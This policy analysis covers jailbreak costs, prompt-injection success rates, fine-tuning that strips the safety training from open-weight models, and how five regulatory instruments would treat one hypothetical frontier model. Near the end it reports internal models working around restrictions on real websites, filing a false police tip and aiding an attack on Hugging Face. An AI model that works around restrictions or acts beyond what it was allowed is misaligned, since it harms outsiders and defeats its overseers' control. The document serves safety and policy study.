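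The strength of safeguards also varies widely between developers. Some recent systems fell to simple, widely available attacks, while others resisted specialists for many hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

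In July 2026, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four hosted models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of under $300 for each of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

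A hostile government or criminal group could easily afford $14,000, and a failed search does not prove that no cheaper attack exists. Still, the gap between the companies is hard to excuse. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards that consists entirely of defences some developers already use, so companies with weaker safeguards would not have to invent anything to meet it. The year before, xAI had dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards from its final safety framework.

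Developers' figures cited in *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) show that the success rate of prompt injection attacks fell slightly between 2024 and 2025, but attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent, because 1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.5. An attacker given 50 tries would then succeed at least once about 97 per cent of the time.

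On those assumptions, a safeguard that blocks 93 out of 100 attacks gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. A hosted model's developer can notice the failed attempts and close the account. It can also put several safeguards in sequence. If three layers each missed one attack in ten and failed independently, together they would miss one in a thousand. But Bengio and colleagues caution that attackers can design a single attack to break each layer in turn. The layers then do not fail independently, so together they would miss more than one attack in a thousand.

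Hosting matters most after a safeguard has failed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using it, because a jailbreak had exposed its cyber abilities. Anthropic could not separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. It addressed the weakness, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. By the end of July, FAR.AI had reported that Fable 5 resisted all its attacks.

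Withdrawing the model this way is roughly what the 2023 white paper asked developers to be able to do at short notice. Every legitimate user lost access for nearly three weeks, and nobody knows what attackers did with the model in its first three days. But the withdrawal worked, and it would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the weights.

### Open-weight models and resistance to modification

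Anyone who has a model's weights can undo its safety training cheaply. Davies estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. UK AISI saw much less progress in defending open-weight models than closed ones.

The developers of open-weight models have nevertheless improved the safeguards they can still provide. When CAISI, the US testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it tried to hijack AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) built on them. Agents using the most secure of these models were 12 times more likely than those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The following summer, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, the Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments under its old name,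 Zhipu. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the model's refusal training intact. It gave the model 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them both times. It refused none of ten other tasks, which involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack but stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models did.

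CAISI treated these figures as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, since a person who runs a copy can get around any of its safeguards. The better refusal training in GLM-5.2 helps a business whose AI assistant reads email from strangers, but it does very little to stop a user who wants to misuse the model.

Researchers have tried to make models whose protections survive modification. One approach, unlearning, trains a finished model further to suppress what it knows about a dangerous subject. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. Other researchers edit how a model represents concepts such as violence, but people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often reverse these edits too. The likely reason is that such methods hide knowledge without destroying it.

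A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. If a model was not trained on the specialist literature on dangerous viruses, for example, an attacker cannot recover that knowledge and has to teach the model the subject. Filtering data this way can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is the best evidence so far that an open-weight model can keep some of its protection after release, although the defences used for comparison are very weak.

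Filtering has limits of its own:

- Training datasets are so large, and contain so many languages, that filters are expensive and make mistakes.
- Whether a document is harmful can depend on its context, as it can for a user's request.
- Filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and better against complex tasks such as weapons development than against simple ones such as writing offensive text.
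- The filtered model is also less useful to people with good reasons to ask about the subject.
- A user can supply the missing information later, for example by connecting the model to a search engine.

Filtering training data helps least against cyberattacks, the field in which governments have most closely measured the progress of open-weight models. A developer can remove much of virology from the data and still have a good general assistant, but a model that writes and repairs software well has much of the knowledge an attacker needs. Customers pay for the ability to write and repair software, so developers have little reason to remove it.

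OpenAI used some of these techniques for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It also fine-tuned the models for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and reported that the modified versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. SB 1047 would have required developers to explain how their tests accounted for such modifications, and OpenAI's work showed that at least one developer could run a test of that kind. But the result reflects only what OpenAI's staff could achieve with the methods of 2025, and anyone can keep trying with better methods as long as copies of the models exist.

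Bengio and colleagues describe the technical protections for open-weight models as "immature". Developers can still release a model to progressively larger groups before publishing its weights, and websites that host models can remove versions modified for harmful purposes. Removal discourages casual users but does not affect copies already made.

### NTIA's test of marginal risk

Executive Order 14110 asked the Commerce Department to study open weights, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its findings in July 2024. NTIA's main test was marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model's weights adds beyond what closed models and other technologies already create. For example, publishing a model that only repeats dangerous instructions anyone can find with a search engine adds little risk.

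NTIA's *Recommendations* concluded that the evidence on marginal risk was too thin to justify restrictions and also too thin to rule them out for the future. NTIA worried that an early ban would stop researchers from gathering the evidence that the government needed. It advised the government to proceed in three steps:

1. Collect evidence, including tests of the strongest closed models, since open-weight models were likely to reach the same abilities later.
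2. Compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk.
3. Act when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. The possible measures ranged from securing the physical materials that an attacker would need to allowing only hosted access to a model, or prohibiting its release altogether.

The plan depended on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between when a closed model gains an ability and when an open-weight model matches it. Restrictions work best during that time, because an ability may be impossible to remove from circulation once an open-weight model has it. The government would need to notice the new ability, assess it and act before that time ran out, and NTIA admitted that it did not yet have the capacity to do this for many risks.

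The UK and US governments have both estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. CAISI made its own estimates when it assessed GLM-5.2.

| Tester and subject | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Gap |
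|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber abilities | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall abilities | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

Through most of 2025, the gap in cyber abilities between closed and open-weight models was 6 to 10 months. It may not keep shrinking, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in April 2026. UK AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances. Even seven months is very little time for a government to act. Most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would take effect only 18 months after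 it became law.

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows how monitoring works in practice. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the model as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American testers UK AISI and CAISI published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had asked the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.

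In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Because the network had no active defenders, the testers concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Moonshot later published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

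This case fits the first two steps of NTIA's plan. Officials had evidence before the weights were released, and it showed that the model was well behind the leading models. But if the evidence had been more worrying, the American government could not simply have ordered a Chinese company to keep its weights private. NTIA had foreseen that restrictions would depend on agreement between countries. That matters more now than in 2024, because Chinese companies developed all three of the open-weight models in these tests.

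The comparison with stronger closed models also makes Kimi K3's marginal risk look smaller than it probably was. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the US models to measure their full abilities, but an ordinary attacker would face those safeguards. An ability is less available when using it requires a jailbreak that costs thousands of dollars than when it comes with a free download. So the marginal risk of publishing a model rises as the safeguards on equally capable hosted models improve.

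Price matters for the same reason. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Marginal risk has a further weakness as a test, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. If every new open-weight model raises the risk by 10 per cent, and officials consider that increase acceptable, then after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times its original level (1.1^10 ≈ 2.6), although every release passed the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point without the numbers. A government could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

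NTIA was reasonable not to recommend restrictions in 2024, given the evidence it had, and its advice to keep measuring has served both governments well. But its confidence that they could act in time now looks misplaced.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

Testing before release makes sense only if it reveals something about the harm a model will do. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed that it does. They argued that harm depends on who uses a model, for what purpose and against which defences, and that the model has little of this information. A fraudulent email may contain only polite, ordinary sentences, with the danger in the link or attachment that the fraudster adds afterwards. A model that refused to write such sentences would be useless to honest businesses.

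Narayanan and Kapoor compared trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can misuse. They thought the main defences belong downstream, where an attack would do damage. Email services can scan for fraudulent links, and software companies can repair flaws before attackers find them. Narayanan and Kapoor still saw a use for red-teaming as an early warning of what attackers might soon be able to do, but not as a way to certify that a model is safe.

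Both men contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so their views are not fringe. NTIA likewise expected that the most effective way to reduce risk would often lie downstream of the weights. Anderljung and colleagues had also listed missing context as part of the deployment safety problem, but concluded that governments should start earlier, when a developer is deciding whether to release the model.

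CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The model refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose and none of the tasks that didn't state one. A security team testing its own company's software might set the same tasks, so a model that refused them all would also refuse to help defenders.

The case is weaker for abilities that are dangerous in almost any setting. Very few people legitimately need help designing a pandemic pathogen, and a developer can refuse everyone else without losing much. UK AISI notes that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to safeguard for this reason. Its research also suggests that models can add to what search engines provide. When it asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, the odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times higher for those who used a frontier model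 than for those who had only the internet. Writing a protocol falls far short of making a weapon, but a test of marginal risk needs this comparison with internet access alone.

Downstream defences also take time to build. Email filters already exist and improve constantly, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best, and many organisations are slow to install security updates. UK AISI argues that safeguards on the leading models are useful partly because they delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which people can strengthen the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor want. On this view, both model safeguards and downstream defences are needed, and the case for testing before release is strongest where downstream defences are weakest.

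The objection applies more to some pre-release tests than to others. It counts against a claim that a model is safe because it refused a list of harmful requests, but much less against dangerous-capability evaluations, which Shevlane and colleagues meant as measurements of what a model could do for someone who got past the refusals. Such evaluations cannot establish how much harm will follow, but defenders can use the results to decide what to prepare for, and a developer can use them to see what it would be giving away with the weights.

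Publishing a model's weights is hard to reconcile with relying on defences outside the model. It removes the developer's own outer defences and leaves email providers, hospitals and software companies to provide the rest, and they may have only a few months to prepare.

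## What each instrument would have required of the same model

Suppose an American company spends $150 million training a general-purpose language model with 2 × 10^26 operations. For some months, only its engineers use the model, mainly to write code. The company then sells access to it as a hosted service, and a year later it publishes the weights. One outsider spends $50,000 fine-tuning a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Another company spends $12 million training a copy further, using 4 × 10^25 operations.

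For this comparison, we assume that the developer has signed the July 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice, and that it does business in Europe and California. We also assume that its model is more powerful than any other on the market when the hosted service opens, and that Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 are both in force with their original thresholds. In reality, President Trump revoked the order and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

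### Training and internal use

Four of the five instruments apply before training begins. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate its training compute before the main training run. This model will use 20 times the EU threshold, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. It must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it made the estimate.

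Executive Order 14110 requires the company to tell the Commerce Department about the planned training and how it will protect the work from attackers. SB 1047 requires more of the company, which must secure the model, be able to shut it down, publish a redacted safety protocol, and send a copy to California's attorney general. The voluntary commitments are less demanding at this stage. A Seoul signatory assesses risks before training "as appropriate", and under the July 2023 commitments the company has to do almost nothing until there are weights to protect. Once the company has met these requirements, it can start training without anyone's approval.

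The instruments differ on what the company must do once its engineers start using the finished model. The July 2023 commitments require it only to guard the weights. Executive Order 14110 adds no duty for internal use, but the company must report the results of any relevant red-teaming even if it never releases the model. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should already have judged that the risks are below its own thresholds, because it promised not to "develop or deploy" a model that exceeds them.

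SB 1047 treats this stage much like a public release. The company must complete the bill's full assessment and put safeguards in place before the engineers use the model for ordinary work. If an unreasonable risk remains, the engineers may not use the model, and the attorney general can ask a court to stop them. Whether the EU's duties apply depends on what the engineers do with the model.

### The hosted service and the open weights

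The July 2023 commitments begin to require red-teaming with outside experts and a public report when the hosted service opens. The company also has to reward outsiders who find flaws. Executive Order 14110 adds no requirements at this point, and the company can launch before filing its latest results. The Seoul commitments forbid the launch if the company itself finds the remaining risk intolerable.

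In Europe, all the duties for models with systemic risk now clearly apply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. But the company does not need clearance to release the model, and it is more likely to receive questions than an order. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office relies mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough. SB 1047 again requires an assessment and prohibits a release that poses an unreasonable risk.

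Publishing the weights a year later increases the risk more than any earlier step, because the company can no longer monitor or withdraw the model. Yet the July 2023 White House commitments may require no further testing. The companies promised red-teaming for "major public releases of new models", and this model may not count as new after a year on sale. It may also have dropped out of scope altogether, because after a year of competition it is probably no longer more powerful than every released model.

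Executive Order 14110 would have required the company to report who possessed the model's weights. Anyone could obtain the weights once they were published, but the order did not require the company to warn the government beforehand. The Seoul commitments would have required the company to consider foreseeable misuse, which it would have assessed itself.

The EU's rules fit the publication of the weights better. The Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until the end of its use, and expects thorough risk assessments "before key decisions" in that period. Publishing the weights is surely such a decision. The Commission could restrict the release before it happened if it knew of the plan and had grounds to act, but a recall after the release would come too late.

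Before publishing the weights, SB 1047 would also have required the company to consider what modified copies could do, and would have barred the release if those copies posed an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could have asked for an injunction, but only after learning of the danger in time. The bill required no advance notice, so the attorney general might not have heard of the release until it was public.

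### The two fine-tuned copies

Neither outsider has signed the voluntary commitments, so neither has duties under them. Both use far fewer than the 10^26 operations that trigger reporting under Executive Order 14110, but the order does not specify whether a modifier's total includes the original training. If it does, both copies would be above the threshold, and a company that had spent $50,000 would have to report to the Commerce Department much as OpenAI did. The drafters probably did not intend that.

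The EU and California reach opposite results on the $12 million copy. The Commission's usual cutoff is one third of the original training compute:

- One third of 2 × 10^26 operations is about 6.7 × 10^25.
- The $12 million fine-tuning used 4 × 10^25 operations, or one fifth of the original compute, so the outsider does not become a provider.
- At the same price, $50,000 buys about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the original compute.

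However, if the outsider cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the lower cutoff of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations applies. The $12 million fine-tuning uses twelve times that amount, so the outsider would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties of Article 55. Its legal position therefore depends on whether the original developer published its compute figure. The $50,000 copy stays below both cutoffs.

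The Commission calls its one-third rule "indicative", and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals could arguably meet that test however little it cost, although the Commission has given no sign that it would pursue someone who had spent $50,000. The Commission justifies the cutoff partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the removal of safeguards.

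Under SB 1047, the $12 million copy is a new covered model, because the fine-tuning passes both the compute test of 3 × 10^25 operations and the cost test of $10 million. The outsider becomes a developer and needs its own safety protocol before it begins fine-tuning. According to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, only fine-tuning that the outsider does itself counts toward the threshold.

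SB 1047 would also have required any company that operates and rents out a large computing cluster to record the identity, payment method and business purpose of each customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. The company would also have had to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut down the machines promptly, according to the text in AGORA. These rules would have applied to the $12 million job but not to the $50,000 one.

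An outsider who fine-tunes the model for $50,000 has no duties under SB 1047. Mowshowitz reads the bill as holding the original developer responsible for the fine-tuned copy. The legislature probably meant this, although the clause on fine-tuned copies, read literally, excludes it. Calvin adds that the developer is not liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. That defence would rarely work here, since nobody can build a $150 million model for $50,000. The developer might do better to show that another open-weight model would have served the attacker equally well.

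| Instrument | What must the company test before release? | Do the rules assume that safeguards will hold? | Can anyone stop a release? | Who answers for the modified copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 commitments | Five areas of risk, with outside experts, before the hosted release | They accept that flaws may remain, and offer rewards for finding them | Only the company | Nobody |
| Executive Order 14110 | Nothing, but it must report relevant tests it has run | No | Only the company | Nobody, on the likeliest reading |
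| Seoul commitments | Severe risks, by methods the company chooses | Yes, if the company judges them adequate | Only the company, which must apply its own thresholds | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks, including by adversarial testing | Not when classifying the model, but they count as mitigation | The Commission | The original developer, for changes it could foresee; the $12 million modifier, if it cannot estimate the original compute |
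| SB 1047 | Critical harms, including those from modified copies | Only in part, since tests must also cover their removal | A court, at the attorney general's request | The original developer for the $50,000 copy, probably; the modifier for the $12 million copy |

The European Commission's guidelines are stricter about safeguards than the wording of the EU AI Act suggests. The Commission rejects the argument that a powerful model belongs outside the systemic-risk category because its developer has reduced the danger. The developer can still use those safeguards to show that it is meeting the duties that come with the category.

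### Why regulators used training compute

Executive Order 14110, the EU AI Act and SB 1047 all use training compute to decide which models to cover, mainly because a developer knows the figure before anyone can test the model. Another reason, according to the Commission, is that training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so a single figure reflects both. Developers can estimate it from their hardware or the model's design.

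The Commission nevertheless calls compute "an imperfect proxy". It also uses compute, at 10^23 operations, to indicate whether a model is general-purpose. In one of its own examples, a model uses 10^24 operations to learn only to transcribe speech, so it is well above that figure but is not general-purpose. The Commission says it may consider benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, in future. Benchmarks measure something closer to what regulators care about, but they can't be run until a model exists.

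The July 2023 voluntary commitments applied to models "overall more powerful" than those already released, with no numerical threshold. A company could argue that its model was better at mathematics but worse at writing than a rival's, and so not more powerful overall. A compute threshold sounds further from the real concern than overall power does, but it gives the developer and the regulator the same number to check.

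### Which models the thresholds cover in 2026

Very few models, GPT-4 among them, exceeded 10^25 operations when the EU's negotiators agreed on that figure in December 2023. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The first released model above 10^26 was probably xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, at an estimated 4 to 5 × 10^26 operations. More models have passed both figures since, but an exact count is impossible because leading developers seldom publish their training compute.

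Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models could pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

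The EU's compute threshold is awkward because the Act aims at the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that their level of ability will rise over time. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations was at the frontier in 2023 and is far behind it now, but its developer must still notify the Commission and prove that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk category. The threshold increasingly works as a filing requirement, and a small AI Office has to review the filings.

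A higher threshold would reduce that work but miss more of the efficient models. DeepSeek's V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, shows the problem. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

- 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Training DeepSeek's V3 took a third of the computing set as the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Yet DeepSeek built R1 from V3 with little further training, and in January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of reasoning. The thresholds also don't count the computing a model uses to answer a question, although models often do better when they use more of it. Of the three laws, only the EU Act lets a regulator individually designate a model that falls below the threshold.

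SB 1047's cost test would also have let a model escape regulation because computing prices had fallen. The invented developer paid 75 cents for every 10^18 operations, while the outsider who later spent $12 million paid 30 cents. At the later price, a rival could have repeated the whole original training run for $60 million. The rival's model would have been just as capable and dangerous, but SB 1047 would not have applied to it because its training cost was below the $100 million minimum. The EU Act and Executive Order 14110 would have covered both models.

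Compute thresholds remain useful for finding the largest training runs before they start, but they no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and may never have done so. The EU threshold covers many models well behind the frontier, and both thresholds can miss a strong open-weight model that was trained efficiently.

One alternative is a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering models whose training runs were at least a tenth the size of the largest would add about 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep the workload steady, but developers would find it harder to predict whether the rule applied to them, and a model could drop out of scope without becoming any safer.

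A regulator could instead use a low compute threshold to decide which models to examine, and then base the heavier duties on what the tests find. The EU Act already allows some of this, but the Commission has been slow to develop the second step. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note included a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, while work on the other criteria for systemic risk became a lower priority.

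### When internal use counts as deployment

A company can use a model long before releasing it to the public. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Apollo, which studies AI safety, considers autonomous AI research one of the most consequential and potentially most worrying uses of an internal model.

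Two episodes from 2026 show that internal models can affect outsiders. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, October 2026).

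OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was more serious. The company disclosed in its technical report that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). The July 2023 commitments would have required OpenAI to protect that model's weights from theft, but not to test what the model might do to other people's computers.

None of the instruments would have done much about the false tip. SB 1047 and the EU's Code both require incident reports only for serious harm or the risk of it. That limit is reasonable for rules about catastrophes, since a regulator that received reports of every small mishap might overlook the important ones. But a model that works around a restriction to fill in a web form may do the same when the stakes are higher, so the company at least needs to notice the minor cases.

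It is less clear whether the EU Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to serving its customers or that affects people's rights in the EU. In the invented example, the Act would probably apply from the first months if the engineers used the model to write the software behind a service that European customers pay for. It might not apply if they used it only for experiments.

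*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four readings of the Act that would bring internal models within its scope, and the exceptions that could keep them out. The exception for scientific research and development is the most complicated. A company could say that using a model to help design its successor is research, although this is the use that most concerns Apollo.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered some internal uses of a model. It exempted only uses "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model" and uses needed to comply with the law. Testing a model would have been exempt, but using it to write code or train a different model would not. The law firm Foley (2024) noted that summer that an earlier version restricted commercial and public use without mentioning private use, so its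 effect on companies with in-house models was unclear.

By late 2026, this was a practical question for the leading developers. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios (November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

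If the invented developer kept the model internal, it would avoid the July 2023 commitments on red-teaming and public reports, and perhaps the EU's duties as well. It would still have to report under Executive Order 14110. Under SB 1047 it would keep all its duties, and if the risk was unreasonable, it could not use the model even internally. Under rules that begin at release, a company therefore has the fewest duties when it considers its model too dangerous to sell. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Six days after the article appeared, the company paused the general release of new advanced models, which does not in itself stop its own staff from using them.
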